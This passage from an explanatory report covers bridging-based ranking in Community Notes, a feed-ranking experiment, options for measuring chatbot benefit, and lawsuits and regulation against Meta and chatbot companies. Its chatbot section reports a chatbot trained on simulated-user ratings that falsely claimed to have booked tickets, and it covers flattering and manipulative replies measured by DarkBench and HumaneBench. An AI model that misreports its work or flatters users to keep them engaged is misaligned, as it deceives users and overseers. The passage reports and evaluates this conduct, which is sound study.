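For note A, the equation gives 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.95 for the larger group and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.40 = 0.15 for the smaller one, matching the votes. Note A has more support than note B, but its score falls short of the 0.40 threshold. Note B appears on the post because both groups found it equally helpful.

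The example leaves out a penalty that pulls every estimate toward zero, which prevents a few votes from determining the result. The penalty is five times as heavy on quality as on viewpoint. *Birdwatch* (2022) explains that the software therefore uses viewpoints to account for as much of the voting as it can before attributing any of it to the note's quality.

This makes it hard for one side to publish a note by voting in large numbers. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) shows that another favorable vote from someone who shares the note's viewpoint can even lower its score. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out a different weakness. The penalty keeps people who have rated few notes close to zero on the viewpoint scale, so they look neutral, and neutral-looking raters have the most influence on quality. So someone trying to manipulate a note might do better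 with little-used accounts than with committed partisans. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), X has added other defenses, including software that looks for groups who rate together and a waiting period to collect more votes.

Caution also keeps many notes from appearing. *Needs More Ratings* counts 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every check in the core model except the 0.40 threshold, and identifies the penalty on quality as the main barrier. But notes with support from both sides do seem to be better. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that people rated them more helpful and that they did more to correct false information.

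The system does not appear to favor notes from one end of its scale. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) checked 1.57 million notes and found that a note's viewpoint alone predicted no better than chance whether it was published or rejected. But agreement isn't the same as accuracy, and a true correction stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Community Notes ranks notes, not the posts in a feed. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality, which suggested that the same principle might improve a feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of adding constructive material to feeds, including some based on bridging. Judges chose three from competition entries, and the organizers added two of their own.

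A browser extension changed what 9,386 adults saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants used the sites on desktop computers, and one group kept its usual feeds.

| Ranking | What it changed | Affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No significant change |
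| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | The same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | No significant change |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | No significant change |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

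Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about two points in the ten-day trial by Piccardi and colleagues. Part of the reduction came from people feeling cooler toward their own party.

The researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes. If the rankings did nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would look significant (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The result is more convincing than this calculation suggests because all five estimates pointed in the same direction and earlier experiments had found similar effects. Well-being, knowledge of the news and support for partisan violence did not change.

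The effect on use varied by platform. People spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that healthier ranking need not conflict with the business model. That is fair for X, whose own ranking evidently did not get as much time from these people as it could have. Facebook's managers might disagree, because for someone who spends 20 minutes a day on the site, 22 seconds is nearly 2% of that time, a costly loss for a company that sells ads.

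Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, possibly because people dislike bad news and posts that contradict their beliefs. The researchers had judged lower polarization to be good for people, but some participants enjoyed the resulting feeds less. The version that moved toxic posts down had no significant effect on reported experience, so it is probably the best candidate for a platform to try.

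Diverse Approval is closest to Community Notes in approach, but it did not significantly reduce polarization, and people spent less time on X. It was a weak test of bridging because a language model was used to predict what the average Republican and Democrat would like. The experiment also left out phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and like other trials on individuals, it could not show how publishers would adapt.

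### What a chatbot company could measure

Bridging is of little use for private chatbot conversations because no other users see them. A company can still ask users about their conversations, but it faces the same temptation to choose questions whose answers predict whether users will return. Han and colleagues chose hearts as the signal for training Meta's chatbot partly because hearts were more closely related to retention than thumbs-up ratings were.

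The alternatives differ in how much they affect what a company releases. Two are public benchmarks, DarkBench and HumaneBench. Another uses OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for how models should behave.

| What is measured | Who measures it | Effect on launches |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the user finished the task | Companies | A stated aim at OpenAI, with no published threshold |
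| Benefit or regret some weeks later | Mostly researchers running trials | None known |
| Replies to users who seem emotionally reliant | OpenAI | Part of its standard tests before release |
| Manipulative or unhealthy replies (DarkBench, HumaneBench) | Outside groups | Reported only |
| Adherence to the Model Spec | OpenAI | Reported, with no published threshold |

#### Task completion

OpenAI says it wants people to get done what they came to do. For some tasks that is easy to check, for example by running tests on code or looking up a booking. Asking the user is less reliable. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to claim falsely that it had booked a ticket because simulated users gave it better ratings when it did. A company could have caught this by checking the booking system.

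Software can automatically check whether a chatbot has completed many kinds of tasks, so it doesn't matter that few users answer surveys. A chatbot that finishes tasks sooner will also get fewer messages, but under a flat subscription that saves the company money. Task completion doesn't work as a measure when the user has no task. Someone who talks to a chatbot because they are lonely may want the conversation to go on, and the company can't tell from its logs whether an hour of it did them any good.

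#### Benefit or regret weeks later

For conversations like that, a company could follow up after a few weeks and ask whether the person acted on the advice and is glad they did, or whether they would have preferred to spend less time on the chatbot. The delay matters because first impressions can mislead. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred flattering advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship, and the friendly chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested lost most of their early appeal within a month.

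A company with an audience the size of ChatGPT's could survey enough people to detect small differences between two groups. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattery's effect on social satisfaction was 0.20 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the company would need about 400 answers in each group (16 ÷ 0.20²). If only one person in 20 replied, it would have to ask 8,000 people in each group. For a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, it would have to ask 128,000 in each group.

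The harder problem is that some users may not reply, including those who gave up the chatbot in disgust and those in a crisis. A company could partly correct for this by comparing the activity of people who answered and people who didn't, as Meta did with its feed surveys. Delayed surveys are hard to game because the chatbot must still seem helpful a month later. But a team on OpenAI's new six-month schedule may not want to wait a month for every answer.

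#### Tests of emotional reliance

A company can also test a model before releasing it. OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. In these tests, software grades the model's replies in difficult conversations where a user shows signs of depending on ChatGPT at the expense of other people or responsibilities. An updated version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard for replies 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

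Such a test comes closest to the check OpenAI lacked in April 2025, when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o. It needs no answers from users and can run before every launch. Its weakness is that OpenAI writes the conversations, decides what a good reply is and grades the results. A model can also learn to do well on recognizable cases of dependence without changing how it treats a user who is only beginning to rely on it. The 97% describes what the model writes, and only a trial with real users can show whether people become less dependent.

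#### DarkBench and HumaneBench

Outside benchmarks let people compare companies. DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, has 660 prompts designed to test chatbots for manipulative behavior. One of its six categories is "user retention", which covers attempts to build a sense of friendship with the user. Others include sycophancy and favoring the developer's own products.

Building Humane Technology, a group of developers and researchers, released HumaneBench later that year. The group tested 15 models on 800 realistic situations, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. It ran each model with its usual instructions, with instructions to put people's well-being first, and with instructions to disregard it. All the models did better when told to put well-being first, but about two-thirds became actively harmful when told to disregard it. The result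 is relevant to models that other companies build into their apps, since the maker of a companion app can write whatever instructions it likes.

Language models judged most of the replies in both benchmarks, and developers can train a model to do well on public prompts. The benchmarks also rely on debatable ideas of what is good for people. A reply scored as a bid for friendship on DarkBench might comfort someone with nobody else to talk to. A low score should therefore lead to a trial with users, but it does not show that users have been harmed.

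#### Human agency and care in the Model Spec

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models should serve what people value, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. The company also removed much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks capable models must use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

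Human agency and care give OpenAI's staff grounds to object to a chatbot that flatters people or makes itself hard to leave, even if users return to it often. But staff still need a way to measure whether a chatbot follows these values. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described a set of difficult prompts, written by models and reviewed by experts, that test how well a model follows each principle in an earlier version of the Model Spec. Broad values are harder to test than specific rules. Two graders may disagree about whether a reply was caring, even though they can easily agree on whether it gave instructions for making a bomb.

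The values can also conflict. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT every night to tell them that a former partner was to blame for everything. Following the request respects their stated wishes, but caring for them might mean suggesting that they talk to a friend. If that annoys them and they stop coming back, the caring reply will count as a failure when measured by return rate. OpenAI can give the Model Spec priority over the return rate in such cases, but it has not published a rule for how much usage it would give up.

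## Courts and legislatures raise the cost, 2023–2026

OpenAI decides how much usage to give up to follow its Model Spec, and it can reverse that decision. A law or a court order leaves a company less choice. In 2026 Meta lost two jury trials over harm to young users and then agreed to pay most US states up to $17.1 billion. By then families had also sued chatbot companies, and several governments had written rules for companion chatbots.

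### From harmful content to harmful design

Section 230 blocks most lawsuits over users' posts, so lawyers argued that the app itself was a defective product and that its maker had failed to warn people. The company itself builds the autoplay, late-night notifications and weak age checks, regardless of what users post.

In November 2023 a federal court let negligence and design claims proceed if they did not depend on publishing or monitoring other people's content, according to *Meta / Facebook / Instagram*, pq-cybarg's anonymous record of the litigation. The court later limited some of the states' claims because of Section 230. By October 2025 it was handling more than 2,000 cases.

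States could also sue over deception, because a company's statements about safety are its own words. New Mexico used both approaches when it sued Meta in December 2023. *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing published by the New Mexico Legislature, says the case concerned Meta's design choices and deceptive statements, "not user content". Internal studies were valuable exhibits because they showed what Meta knew when it made those statements.

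Design and content are hard to separate in practice. Endless scrolling keeps people up at night only if the posts interest them, and a company that chooses which posts to show is doing something close to editing.

### Two verdicts in two days

On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the risks its platforms posed to children. It set the penalty at $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

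The Los Angeles jury deliberated much longer, for more than 40 hours over nine days, on a 20-year-old woman's claim that Instagram and YouTube hooked her as a child. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report that it found the companies behind both platforms negligent in designing or operating them. Jurors split 10–2 on questions about negligence, and California requires only nine votes in a civil case. They also found that both companies had acted with malice, which allowed them to add punitive damages. The Daily Journal gives the amounts.

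| | Meta | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million |

Claims Journal (2026) reports that TikTok and Snap had settled just before the trial. Google said it would appeal and that the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it called a streaming platform and "not a social media site". Meta said it was weighing its options, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

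This was a test case, which lawyers use to estimate what similar claims are worth. Meta takes in $4.2 million about every 11 minutes, but if it lost 2,000 similar cases at that amount each, it would owe $8.4 billion. Many of those cases would probably be weaker than this one.

The main criticism of the Los Angeles verdict is that nobody can tell how much of one person's distress came from an app. Meta blamed the woman's difficulties at home. In California, a negligent company is liable if its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if there were other causes, so the jury didn't have to determine the app's exact share. The criticism still has force, because the small average effects that deactivation experiments found in adults can't show what happened to one girl over ten years. The jury had to rely on her history and on expert witnesses, as juries do in many injury cases, and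 another jury could reasonably have decided differently.

### New Mexico's orders

In the second phase of the New Mexico case, held without a jury, the state's First Judicial District Court (2026) ruled on August 6 that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. The court found that Meta intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to hold users' attention, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (Volack and Zahn, 2026).

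Judge Bryan Biedscheid accounted for other causes of the harm by ordering Meta to repair it "to the extent of its contributions" (MLex, 2026). He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, which brought New Mexico's total to $942 million. He also required warnings on the platforms, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. The orders apply only in New Mexico, and PBS News reports that Meta had no deadline to carry them out and planned to appeal.

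In October, Meta was ordered to pay New Mexico a much larger penalty, $25 billion, for deceiving Facebook users about privacy, as PBS News reported in *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026). The penalty exceeds everything Meta agreed to pay the 47 states over young people's use of its apps, but because it concerned privacy, counting it as a cost of engagement optimization would be a mistake.

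### The settlement with 47 states

In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out the states' federal case against Meta before trial. The complaint described Meta's core business as turning users' attention into advertising revenue, according to a ruling on FindLaw. Four states went to trial in Oakland on August 18, seeking about $200 billion. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, without admitting wrongdoing.

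The main terms cover users aged 13 to 17. The digital rights group EFF (2026) quotes many of them in full.

| Subject | What Meta must do | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time | Stop access after two hours across Facebook and Instagram, not counting videos of 22 minutes or more | A parent |
| Night | Block access from midnight to 6 a.m., except to messages | A parent |
| Notifications | Silence them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days | A parent |
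| Pauses | Interrupt use after 60 and 90 minutes a day | A parent |
| Likes | Hide the number of likes and reactions | A parent |
| Filters | Block those that imitate cosmetic surgery | Nobody |
| Feed | Offer a chronological feed without personalization | The teenager, or a supervising parent |

Several of these terms, including hidden like counts and the ban on filters, revive proposals that Meta had rejected or made optional. Most of the protections are now on by default, which is the important change.

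Meta must also check ages within a year instead of trusting the birth date a user enters. Commercial age checks may mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults. Meta's own methods may initially miss up to 14% and 7% of these groups, respectively. Out of 1,000 users aged 16, 140 could therefore escape the limits in the first year even if nobody tried to cheat.

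#### What it costs

Meta guaranteed $12.2 billion of its settlement with the states, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). The rest depends on whether Meta's rivals accept similar terms. Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) compares the full $17 billion with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The settlement is about 8% of that revenue.

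However, Meta will pay over ten years, at most $1.7 billion a year. That is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue, and less than the roughly $2 billion a year it would lose if people spent 1% less time on its apps. The payments are also fixed, so Meta will not owe less if it makes its feed less absorbing. The limits on use matter more than the money for the company's future decisions.

JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Texas settled separately with Meta for more than $1 billion. Florida refused to join the $17 billion deal. Its attorney general called the sum "weak" and said the state would not be bought off for "pennies on the dollar", according to Law360's *AG Says Florida Won't Take Part In Meta's 'Weak' $17B Deal*.

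#### Approval and the cases that remain

Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal with 29 states on the day the parties announced it, after questioning lawyers about the details (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Other states had sued in their own courts.

The settlement leaves individuals and school districts free to pursue their claims. In May, Meta had settled the first school district case due for trial, brought by Breathitt County in Kentucky, but more than 1,000 other districts had sued. TikTok also faces state lawsuits, and in March a Minnesota court refused to dismiss that state's case.

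### Do the terms touch the metric?

None of the settlement's main terms requires Meta to stop judging its feed by sessions or time spent. In *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), the nonprofit Center for Digital Democracy argues that Meta will remove like counts but not "the reason it built them", which is to hold attention it can sell to advertisers. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Stanford privacy researcher Jennifer King points out that the terms do not address infinite scroll.

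The daily limit changes how much Meta gains by raising the metric, but only for some users. Suppose one teenager spends three hours a day on the two apps and another spends 50 minutes. The limit cuts the first teenager's use by an hour, and making the feed more tempting to that person no longer benefits Meta. But Meta can still gain by getting the second to stay for 80 minutes, and the limit doesn't affect adults.

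One settlement term sets a target unrelated to how much people use Meta's products. Meta must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The target measures how fast Meta responds but not whether the response helps. Arturo Béjar, who testified at the trial, wanted Meta held to independent measurements of the harm teenagers experience.

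An auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but other recommendations are not binding. The public will get summaries, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute expects the full reports to stay confidential, which would leave parents and researchers in much the same position as before Haugen's leak.

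Some state laws come closer to regulating how feeds are ranked. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that require platforms to get a parent's consent before showing minors an "addictive" feed, meaning one personalized with their data. Connecticut enacted a similar requirement in 2026, according to Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Announces Landmark $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement with Meta*. Companies can still optimize for engagement under these laws, but they lose much of the information that makes it effective.

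### Bringing in the rivals

If Meta's competitors accept equivalent terms, the daily limit falls to one hour on each platform, the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and Meta pays the remaining $5 billion or so. Minnesota's announcement lists the competitors as TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, lists only TikTok and YouTube and says each would pay about $5.3 billion.

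Competition may explain why Meta accepted a clause that could make it pay more. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, and a common limit would remove TikTok's advantage. Ichihashi and Kim describe this problem of rivalry. Meta made a similar argument within hours of settling, writing in an open letter to YouTube and TikTok that "we cannot do it alone".

The settlement's stricter terms could lapse if a similar new app attracted at least five million teenagers for at least 30 minutes a day over four months. Critics quoted by Calvert call the arrangement "regulatory capture via litigation", because Meta helped write rules that it now wants its competitors to follow. The clause serves Meta's interests, but it may also be the only practical way to set a limit that teenagers can't avoid by switching apps.

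### Objections about speech and privacy

EFF opposes the settlement because it requires every user, including adults, to have their age assessed, which threatens anonymity. A new user who declines is treated as a teenager after 14 days. The settlement doesn't limit how many adults Meta may wrongly classify as minors, though those adults can appeal.

EFF also worries about what the settlement will stop teenagers from reading. The terms rely on Meta's own categories of unsuitable content, and Meta has used its rule on restricted goods to remove information about abortion medication. States can now enforce those terms, so an attorney general could press Meta to interpret them more broadly. Critics say some of the restrictions would probably violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them, but the settlement avoids that test because Meta agreed to it.

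Time limits for teenagers make these drawbacks hard to avoid, because companies have to know which users are teenagers. A rule about how companies rank posts for everyone would not need age checks, but it would conflict more directly with the companies' own free speech rights.

### Lawsuits against chatbot companies

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, complained to Fortune (2026) that the national settlement lacked his state's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". New Mexico's order sets a looser time limit than the settlement, at 90 hours a month, or an average of three hours a day. But its ban shows that a case about feeds can easily extend to chatbots when one company runs both.

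Families had already sued companies whose only product was a chatbot. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot wrote. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case continue, treating the app as a product for claims about its design. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

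The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependency, citing the model's memory, humanlike manner and flattery. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use. More families sued in November. Florida, which stayed out of the Meta settlement, has also sued OpenAI.

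Section 230 is a weaker defense for chatbot companies than for Meta because a chatbot writes its own answers. Plaintiffs may also find it easier to show what a chatbot told someone, since the conversation is saved, while a feed from five years ago is hard to reconstruct. Causation is no easier to prove, because a transcript can't show what someone in despair would have done without the chatbot.

### Rules for companion chatbots

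In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to answer questions about companion chatbots, including how the companies "monetize user engagement". The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so it could gather evidence through the inquiry but could not use it to impose a penalty.

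States moved faster. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. It requires companies to have a plan for dealing with suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. The law also lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

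An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The final law requires break reminders like Instagram's, except that companies cannot make them optional for users they know to be minors. Reminders every three hours would miss most use, since people in the trial by OpenAI and MIT averaged only about five minutes a day.

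The European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative techniques since February 2025, but only if they distort people's behavior and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban probably would not cover a chatbot that delays a goodbye by a minute. The EU has been more direct about feeds. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations.

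In December 2025, China's internet regulator drafted the rules that come closest to addressing the incentive to maximize engagement. They would forbid companies from having the design goal of replacing users' social contact or making users dependent, and would require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. Under these rules, a company could still track return rates and say its goal is usefulness.

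The usual objection to early rules is that they will keep people from useful products. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill the same day because he feared it would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. A company facing a large lawsuit might stop its chatbot from discussing distress at all, which would be a loss to people like those Vecchione and colleagues interviewed, who had nobody else to talk to. Large companies can also afford lawyers and age checks more easily than small ones.

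### Earlier than for feeds

Most states sued Meta in 2023, 13 years after Instagram's launch. Character.AI faced its first wrongful-death suit about two years after opening to the public, and OpenAI faced one less than three years after releasing ChatGPT. King expects the pressure to continue, and told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers will not have "5-7 years to drag out their kid/teen strategy".

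This gives chatbot companies a reason to act before their income depends heavily on the disputed features. But lawsuits deter some harms much better than others. A family can sue over a death, but people are unlikely to sue because a flattering chatbot made them slightly less satisfied with their friends or less willing to apologize to one, even if it affected millions this way.
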